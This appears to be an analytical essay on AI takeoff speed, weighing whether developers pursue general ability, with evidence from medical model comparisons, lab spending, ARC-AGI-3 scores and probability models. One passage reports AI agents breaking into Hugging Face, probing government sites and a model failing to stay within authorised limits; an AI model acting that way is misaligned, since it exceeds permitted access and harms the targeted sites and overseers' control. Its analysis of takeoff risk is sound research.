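Hanson said he would change his mind if shown single innovations that made a big difference to performance. The Transformer is a good candidate, since Gundlach and colleagues credit it with most of the algorithmic gain they could explain. *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* argues that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence than one. But the next most important change in Gundlach's account, a better balance between model size and training text, was much smaller.

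### General and specialised models in finance and medicine

In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, tried the specialised approach by training BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, on about equal amounts of financial and general text. Later that year Xianzhi Li, Samuel Chan and colleagues reported in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* that GPT-4, OpenAI's general model, did better than BloombergGPT at judging the tone of financial news and at answering questions that required arithmetic on company reports. GPT-4 did worse at picking out names in financial documents, where smaller models trained for that one job were still ahead.

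Bloomberg had paid *c* for its own model. A rival bank could use GPT-4 for little more than *a*, because OpenAI had already paid *F* and was spreading the cost over millions of users. Comparing the two models gives only weak evidence about whether financial training helps, since GPT-4 was also trained with far more computing power.

Medicine has a longer record, and the results vary with the task. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) recounts that GPT-4 scored 90.2 per cent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with carefully designed prompts and no specialised medical training. But *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) found that freely available medical models beat the general Llama 2 models at clinical reasoning in every size tested. GPT-4 scored 71.3 out of 100 at finding disease names in text, while the best specialised system scored 90.

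Comparisons of this kind can mislead if the two models differ in more than their medical training. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) therefore compared each of seven medical language models with the general model it was built from. When each model was given suitable prompts, the medical versions were seldom clearly better. *BRIDGE* (2025), a test on text from real clinical practice, found that most medical versions did worse than general models, partly because they were built on models that were by then out of date. If adapting a model takes a year, a better general model may appear before the work is finished.

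The most recent comparisons concern commercial products and contradict each other. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that the general models did better, and *Nature Medicine* later published a version of the study. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, that version compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini answered 97.4 per cent of licensing-exam questions correctly, against 89.6 for OpenEvidence and 88.4 for UpToDate. It also reports that the general models scored between 77 and 88 per cent in open-ended medical conversations, and the clinical tools a little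 over 60.

One of the journal's reviewers objected strongly to the first version. In the *Peer Review File*, the reviewer accepts that the basic observation may be right but finds fundamental flaws in the study's design and conclusions.

Six months after the first version, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They gave 149 American physicians pairs of answers to real clinical questions, without saying which system had written them. For each system they subtracted the percentage of comparisons it lost from the percentage it won:

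| System | Wins minus losses on accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 points |

OpenEvidence ran the survey and took those questions from its own users. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. Answer length also mattered, because every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83 per cent of its comparisons. OpenEvidence still led on questions from HealthBench, a separate test, though by a smaller margin of 14.1 points.

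Feng and colleagues point out that the earlier study took its questions from real physicians from a version of ChatGPT for organisations. Each kind of tool therefore did better on questions that doctors had typed into that kind of tool. Doctors may well ask the two kinds of tool different things, so both results could be right. Neither result shows which kind is better for patients, and the journalist Simon Spichak reports a lack of independent evaluations and of real-world data on patient outcomes.

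Specialised products can also be built on general models, which blurs the distinction between the two. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes Doctorina, a clinical product with separate functions for questioning the patient, translating and making a final recommendation. Each function ran on a general model bought from OpenAI, and the builders added the specialised parts themselves. Feng and colleagues similarly interpret their own result as evidence that careful engineering for one group of users can add a lot to a model's performance.

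The 2026 dispute in medicine is therefore largely about how much to spend on *a*. Developers still have reason to spend on *F*, because a better general model improves most of the specialised products that companies build on it.

### What the laboratories say and spend

OpenAI's *Charter* (2018) commits the company to AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in January 2024 that his company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence. Such statements help to attract staff and investors, so they are weaker evidence of a company's priorities than its spending is.

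Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four firms planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. This includes much besides AI research. Many of the new computers will serve customers rather than train models, though the same data centres can do either.

Revenue has also grown quickly, although the latest figures are unaudited. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, according to unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a single source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026). Both figures scale up a recent period to a full year, so neither company has yet earned that much in twelve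 months.

Heavy spending on AI makes it harder to produce a sudden jump in capability by spending more. A company that has been spending $1 million on an AI system can suddenly spend a hundred times as much, but a hundredfold rise from $725 billion would cost more than half of the world's annual output. Developers who have already made the obvious gains from scale can't later make them all at once.

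More money also pays for more people to look for simple improvements. Suppose that each research team has a 2 per cent chance per year of finding a particular one, independently of the others:

chance that nobody has found it = 0.98^(teams × years)

With five teams, there is a 36 per cent chance that none has found a given easy improvement after ten years. With a hundred teams, the chance is 13 per cent after one year and 2 per cent after two. The teams then find easy improvements early, while they are worth less, and leave few for a later team with a huge computer to find by chance.

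The calculation fails if the teams copy one another. A hundred laboratories that all refine the same kind of model may explore little more than five would, and Ngo worries that everyone might look in the same wrong place. In that case heavy investment makes the eventual jump bigger, because the data centres will already be built when somebody has the missing idea. Investment reliably uses up the gains that money alone can buy, but the gains that need a new idea will remain unless some of the money funds unfashionable research.

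### Incentives that pull away from generality

AI laboratories spend some of their money on whatever sells now. Programming is attractive because companies pay well for it and software can often check the results automatically. Suppose a laboratory gets half its revenue from coding and must choose between a project that raises coding revenue by 10 per cent and one that raises all revenue by 3 per cent. The coding project adds 5 per cent to total revenue, so a laboratory deciding on revenue alone would choose it, even if the other project would improve general ability more.

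Programming is an unusual speciality because AI research consists largely of writing and testing programs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That goal is narrower than AGI, but a system that met it could speed up the development of the other abilities AGI needs. If a laboratory neglects general ability in favour of coding, a sudden jump in capability may therefore become less likely to come from scale and more likely to come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them.

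The pursuit of prestige can draw researchers away from general systems. In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson describes academia as mainly a way for people to show that they are impressive, and says that academics neglect topics where this is hard to do. A researcher who beats a well-known benchmark has a result that colleagues understand at once, while one who spends three years on a general method that doesn't yet beat anything has little to publish. Companies have a weaker form of the same incentive, since record scores attract customers.

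Demand for small, cheap models mostly doesn't push developers towards specialisation, because a small model can still be general. Doctorina's makers saved money by using smaller general models from OpenAI for translation and follow-up questions, and a larger one for the final recommendation. Developers often make a small model by training it to imitate a large one, which gives them a further reason to build the large one first.

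### Pauses and withheld releases

In 2026, accidents gave laboratories a separate incentive to slow down, whatever kind of system they were building. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of Anthropic's riskier training. In September, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) reported a wider pause, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards.

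Laboratories have also held back finished work. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A few days later, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) presented 722 manuscripts from another model, which was also unavailable to the public.

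Withholding a model can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a laboratory's best system improves by one point a month and the laboratory normally releases it every three months, so the public sees steps of three points. If the laboratory skips two releases, the public sees nothing new for nine months and then a step of nine points. AI Impacts' method would find no discontinuity here, because the system kept improving at one point a month. People who had concluded from the quiet period that AI had stalled would still be badly surprised. Releases from rival laboratories would reduce the surprise, unless the rivals were withholding models too.

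A pause in training is different because it interrupts progress itself, and it can create a small overhang if new computers keep arriving. Available computing grows 4.1 times a year, so it would rise by about 6 per cent during a two-week pause, which would hardly show in the next model. It would double during a six-month pause and quadruple during a year-long one. Researchers could also come up with several new ideas to test during the pause, so progress after a long one might be faster than the old trend for a while.

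## What AI research now optimises for

A laboratory may want general ability and have the money to pursue it, but it gets only what its training rewards. Developers train today's leading models in two main stages, which reward different things.

### Prediction and practice

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous collection of text. As GPT-3 showed, this gives the model broad knowledge without anyone choosing the subjects. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of the same name, scaling up pretraining was the dominant approach to AGI from 2019 to 2024.

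The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour in its successful attempts more likely. Developers prefer tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass a set of tests. In one common method, the model tries the same problem several times, and each attempt then counts in training according to how it compares with the others:

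advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of all the attempts

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets the right answer twice. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each right attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong attempt an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes the reasoning in the two right attempts more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

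*ARC-AGI-3* says that models trained this way can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and there is an exact way to tell whether an answer is right. Programming meets both conditions. Running a hospital ward does not meet the second, because the results of a decision may take months to appear and depend on many other things. The paper argues that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge of a field in this way.

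Laboratories also choose which tasks their models practise. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the industry was once distinctive for seeking general intelligence but has converged on coding and AI research. He describes how an engineer at Mechanize, a company that supplies practice tasks, makes each task by spending a week fixing a single failure noticed in a leading model. Pretraining used to produce many new abilities at once, but developers now seem to work on each ability separately.

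If practising some tasks also makes models better at a wide range of others, developers are still indirectly optimising for general intelligence. If it doesn't, they are adding many narrow skills to the general knowledge models gain from pretraining.

### Whether practice in mathematics carries over

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this by training copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. Another wrote its own solutions to the same problems and was rewarded, through reinforcement learning, when its final answer was right.

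The researchers then gave each copy four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning (science, medicine, coding and planning), and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The average scores were:

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
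| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that average come to 51.0.

Both copies of the model got much better at mathematics. The copy that imitated solutions lost more than half of its score on the tasks that need little reasoning, while the copy that learned by reward improved on all three groups of tasks. Huan's team found a similar pattern in more than 20 existing models of different sizes and families. A possible reason is that reinforcement learning changed the model less. On mathematics problems, it mostly affected how readily the model used logical words such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation also changed its use of many words unrelated to the task.

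The average score for other reasoning overstates the typical transfer, because most of the gain came from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 under reinforcement learning. On the remaining three tests, the average rose from 36.6 to 46.2 under reinforcement learning and only to 37.5 under imitation. Some of these gains may come from learning to give answers in the expected form, which a model fresh from pretraining often fails to do.

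Excluding the planning test, reinforcement learning added 26 points in mathematics, about 10 in other reasoning and about 8 on the remaining tasks, so roughly a third of the improvement carried over to other tasks. If the same were true of the largest models, training on mathematics would improve general ability steadily but inefficiently. But the experiment used one fairly small model and one kind of practice, while the leading laboratories train much larger models on many kinds of task at once.

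### A benchmark built to measure generality

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's puzzles, is designed to test how well an AI system copes with something new. Each of its environments is a small game on a grid of coloured cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, so a player can't rely on general knowledge.

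The designers kept only games that at least two out of ten members of the public had completed on their first attempt. They also tried to make every game different from the rest. To test this, they checked whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate programs. If it could, the games probably had too much in common.

An AI system scores well by finishing each level in few moves:

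score for a level = (moves by a good human player ÷ moves by the AI system)²

A system that needs twice as many moves as the human therefore gets 25 per cent for the level. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for five fifteenths.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 per cent. The table adds scores from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

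| Model | Release in 2026 | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. This harness is the same for every company's models. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing a model's memory.

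The scoring makes steady improvement look sudden. Suppose each new model completes one more level of every five-level game, always as efficiently as a good human player. The scores would be about 7, 20, 40, 67 and 100 per cent, so the last step would add five times as much as the first. Squaring has a similar effect on a model that finishes every level but wastes moves. If it cuts its moves from five times the human number to 2.5 times and then to 1.25 times, its score rises from 4 to 16 to 64 per cent.

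The second effect explains less of the sharp rise in scores than one might expect. Once a leading model has worked out the rules of a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves even in the games they solved. The rise thus came largely from models working out the rules of games that earlier models had failed to solve.

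ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" and meaningful progress towards generalisation. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote compact notes in an algebraic shorthand that it made up for each game. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

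Counting moves also leaves out the cost of choosing them. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra thus learned from less experience than people did, but at about 27 times the price.

### General ability or a trained proxy

High scores on earlier versions of the benchmark may have come partly from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them and check the solutions, and then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the model has practised nearly every kind of puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a possible sign of such training in tests of Google's Gemini 3. The model used the ARC puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, though nobody had told it which numbers stood for which colours.

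The designers tried to prevent this in the new version by publishing only 25 demonstration games and making the private ones harder and deliberately different. A laboratory can still train on games that resemble the published ones, and it would be hard to tell from the score alone whether it had.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 with those on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it scored about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with familiar mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in an unusual way.

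Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, although his test can't show what Anthropic did. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a much lower overall score. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though much less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested.

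The harness makes a large difference too. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI found that the official software threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew long. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings of this kind as fair but ruled out software written for the benchmark.

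Such software can conceal a model's lack of generality. Researchers wrote a harness after studying a few of the games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score in one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent. In another game, the model scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. The researchers had supplied the insight that the model lacked, and the harness helped only where their strategy suited the game.

Better memory settings can't explain the whole rise. Even with them, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, while Astra with similar features scored 99.9 per cent on the harder private ones. The most plausible explanation is that laboratories have trained on tasks of this type, and that the training helps with new games of the same type and, to a lesser extent, with other tasks. This is more general than memorising puzzles, but we would also expect it if developers targeted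 the benchmark. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent therefore overstates how much more general the models became in those six months.

### One factor across many benchmarks

A broader measure is less sensitive to training for any one test. Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, using the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues developed. The statistical method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes. In a typical version, every model has an ability, every question has a difficulty, and:

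chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. If *a* is 0.1, the chance rises to 73 per cent for a model 10 points above the difficulty and 88 per cent for one 20 points above.

This method gives each model a single number, so it assumes that one general ability underlies the scores. Evidence for that assumption has to come from methods that allow for several abilities. *BenchMIRT* (Wiggers, 2026), from the research institute Ai2, presents such a method, which examines benchmarks question by question. For example, a question about a grandfather and grandson booking a taxi is meant to reveal prejudice about age, but it also requires a model to keep track of who did what. Across 100 models and more than 34,000 questions, the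 two dominant dimensions were general reasoning and safety.

AI performance has something like a general factor, as human test scores do, but a single mechanism need not produce it. Among children aged 4 to 14, taller ones tend to know more words because both height and vocabulary increase with age. Similarly, newer and larger models usually have more data, computing and practice behind them, which raises their scores on most tests together. The link between size and the general factor is very stable across more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, which fits this explanation.

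A general factor with many causes is a reason to expect a slower takeoff. Developers can raise it by improving any of the causes, and each improvement is useful without the others.

Anthropic's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose sixtyfold between Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Opus 5 in July, but its score on Epoch AI's index rose only from 154.98 to 161.59. That gain of 6.6 points in five and a half months is equivalent to about 14 points a year, the same rate at which the leading models had improved since September 2024.

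### Whether reasoning caused a jump

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration came at about the time laboratories turned to reasoning models such as o1.

If reasoning was a simple improvement that everyone had overlooked, its arrival should show up as a jump. The best model before the first reasoning models was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 in June 2024. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.67 that December. Models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year, so by AI Impacts' method:

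size of discontinuity = (12.67 ÷ 6) − 0.5 ≈ 1.6 years

How many years of progress the jump equals depends on the earlier rate. At 8 points a year, it equals 1.1 years of progress. The best score rose by only 3 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at that rate the jump equals 3.7 years. Both figures are well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

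The faster trend soon mattered more than the jump. Models gain 14 points a year instead of 6, which adds an extra 16 points in two years, equal to another 2.7 years of progress at the old rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether AI progress sped up suddenly or gradually. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures of AI ability, to see which best predicted the following months. On three of the measures, the best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the data can't rule out a gradual acceleration.

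The speed-up also seems to have begun before o1. The break in the index falls in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Scores rose faster among models without reasoning training too, from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 137.63 for GPT-4.5 in about eight months, or roughly 11 points a year. Reasoning was the most visible of several things laboratories were improving at once, which included their use of reinforcement learning in general.

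Some new methods work only once models are large enough. *takes on takeoff*, a list of ways AI progress might jump, calls these overdetermined breakthroughs, because many people would have tried the idea independently. Reasoning models look like a partial example, since training by reward needed fairly capable models to begin with. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of o1, which suggests the field would not have missed the idea for long.

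The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for it and could have missed a change. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to write working code without outside tools. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where laboratories had begun to train models by reward. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

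This pattern both supports and weakens Christiano's case. Progress in mathematics and programming sped up when developers started to select directly for right answers, much as he thinks human abilities did when evolution began to select for them. But his reply to the hominid argument also depends on developers having selected for the right thing all along. In mathematics and programming, they changed what they selected for in about 2024, and something similar could happen in other fields when somebody finds a way to check the answers.

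The index is an imperfect measure of acceleration. *General capability* argues that the size of a point depends on the statistical model, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. Researchers also choose and design benchmarks with current models in mind. If they increasingly favour subjects that laboratories train for, the index will rise faster even if general ability doesn't.

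The trend may have steepened again. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that progress at one laboratory had about doubled, according to Globaia. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the index and includes models the company had not released.

### A missing core

Despite all this progress, AI might still lack the most important part of general intelligence. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that language models lack this part and that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the brain does, will eventually supply it. Billions of people have brains of essentially the same design, and any of them who wants to run a restaurant can work out how without anyone redesigning their brain first.

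Developers of language models might instead collect e-mails and accounts from thousands of successful restaurant owners, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. Byrnes thinks such projects are often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data don't exist. An AI system with the missing core wouldn't need the data or the simulation.

He also guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to bring it far beyond human ability. That would be the failure Ngo worries about, in which the whole field works on the wrong kind of AI while an overhang builds up.

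One reply is that the two approaches may produce the same result. People also go to school and practise for exams. If an AI system could design its own training for restaurant work and complete it quickly and cheaply, it would hardly matter that no human owner learned that way. The training might even be more valuable for an AI system than for a person, because developers can copy a trained system as often as they like. Byrnes accepts that the difference would matter little if such training were always possible, quick and cheap, but he doubts that it will be.

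The example of the brain also doesn't show that a crude version of the missing core would be useless. An AI system that learned new trades half as fast as a person would be very valuable. Long before it could learn as well as a human, the company that built it would have good reason to improve it, and rivals would have good reason to copy it.

Byrnes's conclusion is therefore easier to defend if general intelligence is all or nothing. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argues that it is. His main analogy is Turing-completeness, a simple standard in computing. A machine that meets it can in principle carry out any calculation that any other computer can, while one that falls just short can't. He thinks minds have a similar threshold, above which they can build a model of any situation they meet.

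On this view, language models are below the threshold despite their wide knowledge. If a user defines a nonsense word as −1 and asks for 3 plus that word, a model answers 2. Ruthenis doesn't count this as real learning, because the model is filling in a blank in a pattern it already has. He thinks everything language models do is a more elaborate version of this.

He concludes that there may be an "agency overhang". Labs already train models with far more compute than a minimal general intelligence would need. Once someone worked out how to train for the missing ability, a model might go from having none of it to having much more than a person has within a few steps of a single training run.

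The analogy with computers is weaker than it looks, because crossing the threshold doesn't determine a machine's speed. One machine past the threshold can take a century to do a calculation that a faster one finishes in a second. Ruthenis accepts that a mind might cross the threshold with very little of the new ability and need to develop it further. How suddenly useful ability arrives would then depend on how quickly it grew, which the threshold doesn't determine.

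The results on ARC-AGI-3 also count somewhat against Ruthenis. The benchmark tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules, which is close to what he says language models can't do. Scores rose through 1.5, 7.8 and 30 per cent to 62.7 per cent, and developers achieved this by extending existing methods. Ruthenis could answer that puzzle games also follow patterns, and that newer models have simply learned more of them. That reply is consistent, but it makes the threshold hard to detect from outside, and he admits that a weak general intelligence would look much like a system with no general intelligence.

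### A shortage of things to practise on

Reed agrees that current training doesn't produce general learners, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about takeoff. He thinks AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that for most work there is nothing to practise on. He therefore expects general ability to arrive slowly, one kind of work at a time.

Most text about a job describes it or gives advice, and seldom records someone doing it step by step. Programming is the main exception, since the finished program is itself text. Reed argues that learning from commentary alone is like training AlphaZero on articles about chess. His example is the board game Dominion. A language model that has read a lot about the game can write persuasive advice but plays rather badly.

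More efficient learning, even from a hundredth of the data, would help only where some data exist. Reed does not expect simulations to supply the missing data, because their designers would already have to know what success looks like. He notes that even in programming, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. If a laboratory trained a model against such a grader, the model's score would rise faster than its usefulness.

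Some information doesn't exist until a product is on sale. For example, customers don't know how they will respond to a new service until they can buy it, so nobody can find out in a data centre. Reed concludes that laboratories will have to put AI systems to work throughout the economy and learn from the results, which takes time however clever the systems are.

Building skills one at a time need not be slow. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of job, each job needs 20 fixes, and each fix takes an engineer a week. That is 200,000 weeks of work, which 4,000 engineers could finish in about a year. At $500,000 each, they would cost $2 billion, less than 0.3 per cent of what the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Reed's case therefore depends more on the missing data than on the weekly fixes.

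It also depends on how well practice in one area carries over to others. In Huan's experiment about a third of the gain carried over, and Astra learned private games it had not practised. Both results suggest that a laboratory doesn't need separate data for every task. But games and mathematics problems have clear answers and are easy to repeat, and skill at them may well help little with negotiating a contract or running a factory.

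Byrnes and Reed could both be right about today's systems, but they disagree about whether a much better way of learning is possible without years of varied experience in the world. Reed doubts that anyone could recognise such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. One sign that he is wrong would be an AI system that became competent at an unfamiliar job after a few weeks of doing it, with no special training beforehand. ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of learning, but only on games that people can finish in about 20 minutes.

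### What researchers expect

Many researchers also doubt that current methods are enough to produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in March 2025. Of these, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77 per cent gave AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits a higher priority than pursuing AGI directly.

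The second answer shows that many people in the field are not aiming at general intelligence, although the laboratories that spend the most say they are. The first is harder to interpret, because people could have agreed that scaling alone would fail whether they expected AGI to come from existing methods plus one or two ideas as useful as reasoning, or from a completely different kind of AI. The survey also came out when reasoning models had been on the market for only about six months, a year before ARC-AGI-3.

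## How much the answer changes the probability of a fast takeoff

When Ngo examined Christiano's reply in 2020, he gave a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

Christiano seems to need a yes to both. If no simple changes were available, evolution neglected nothing, and the human jump was sudden because of how intelligence works. If developers also neglect simple changes for years, AI may jump for the same reason that humans did. A commenter therefore multiplied Ngo's figures:

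chance that Christiano's reply fails = 1 − (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.85

The commenter asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a break in trend.

The multiplication is correct only if the answers are independent, meaning that learning one wouldn't change our estimate of the other. Without that assumption, the chance of two yeses could be anywhere from 0 to 30 per cent, and the chance that the reply fails anywhere from 70 to 100 per cent. Ngo thought the questions were closely related. Very clever developers might find a smooth way round even if the paths to intelligence are full of cliffs, and developers who search badly might cause a jump on smooth paths by letting an overhang build up.

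Ngo also had a more general reason for caution. He had started with takeoff speed, then moved to the hominid argument, then to Christiano's reply, and finally to two questions about that reply. At each step he became less confident that he was arguing about the right thing, and he was leaving out most of the other relevant evidence. Suppose that the chance of a break in trend is 20 per cent if Christiano's reply works and 30 per cent if it fails. Someone who thought these equally likely would put the overall chance at 25 per cent, and becoming 85 per cent sure that the reply fails would raise their forecast only to 28.5 per cent.

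Shah and others disputed which side a yes to the first question would support. It could support Yudkowsky instead, by suggesting that similar changes to neural networks remain to be found. Shah thought it likely that simple changes to chimpanzees existed, since humans had evolved somehow. For him, the question was whether AI developers would fail to find such changes.

Ngo, however, meant only changes that fairly short selection for culture could produce. With that meaning, a yes suggests that evolution was neglecting culture, which supports Christiano. But a yes from someone who had the other meaning in mind would support the opposite conclusion, so the 85 per cent depends on how people read the question.

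### A formula for the effect

It is simpler to leave the animals out and ask how much developers' behaviour changes the forecast. Let *r* be the probability that developers optimise for generality throughout. Then:

P(jump) = P(jump | yes) × *r* + P(jump | no) × (1 − *r*)

P(jump | yes) is the chance of a jump if developers optimise for generality, and P(jump | no) is the chance if they don't. Suppose these are 0.2 and 0.5. The values are invented, but they reflect two points from the debate, that a jump may happen even if developers optimise for generality and may not happen if they don't. With Ngo's value of 0.3 for *r*, the chance of a jump is 0.41. Raising *r* to 0.9 lowers it to 0.23.

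The world could also have little time to react because of an intelligence explosion. Suppose that this has an independent chance of 0.4, and count a takeoff as fast in calendar time if either a jump or an explosion happens:

P(fast) = 1 − (1 − P(jump)) × (1 − 0.4)

The total probability of a fast takeoff falls only from 0.65 to 0.54 as *r* rises from 0.3 to 0.9. On these numbers, someone who went from seriously doubting that developers would optimise for generality to being nearly certain of it should still think a fast takeoff slightly more likely than not.

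To see which inputs matter most, we can set *r* to 0.6, which gives a total of 0.59, and then move each input up and down by 0.2 while holding the others fixed:

| Input | Range | P(fast) at the bottom of the range | P(fast) at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers optimise for generality, *r* | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Jump if they don't | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Jump if they do | 0 to 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
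| Fast intelligence explosion | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

The chance of an explosion matters almost four times as much as *r*. How much *r* matters depends on the gap between the two chances of a jump, which is 0.3 here. If jumps almost always came from neglect, so that the gap was 0.8, *r* would matter much more.

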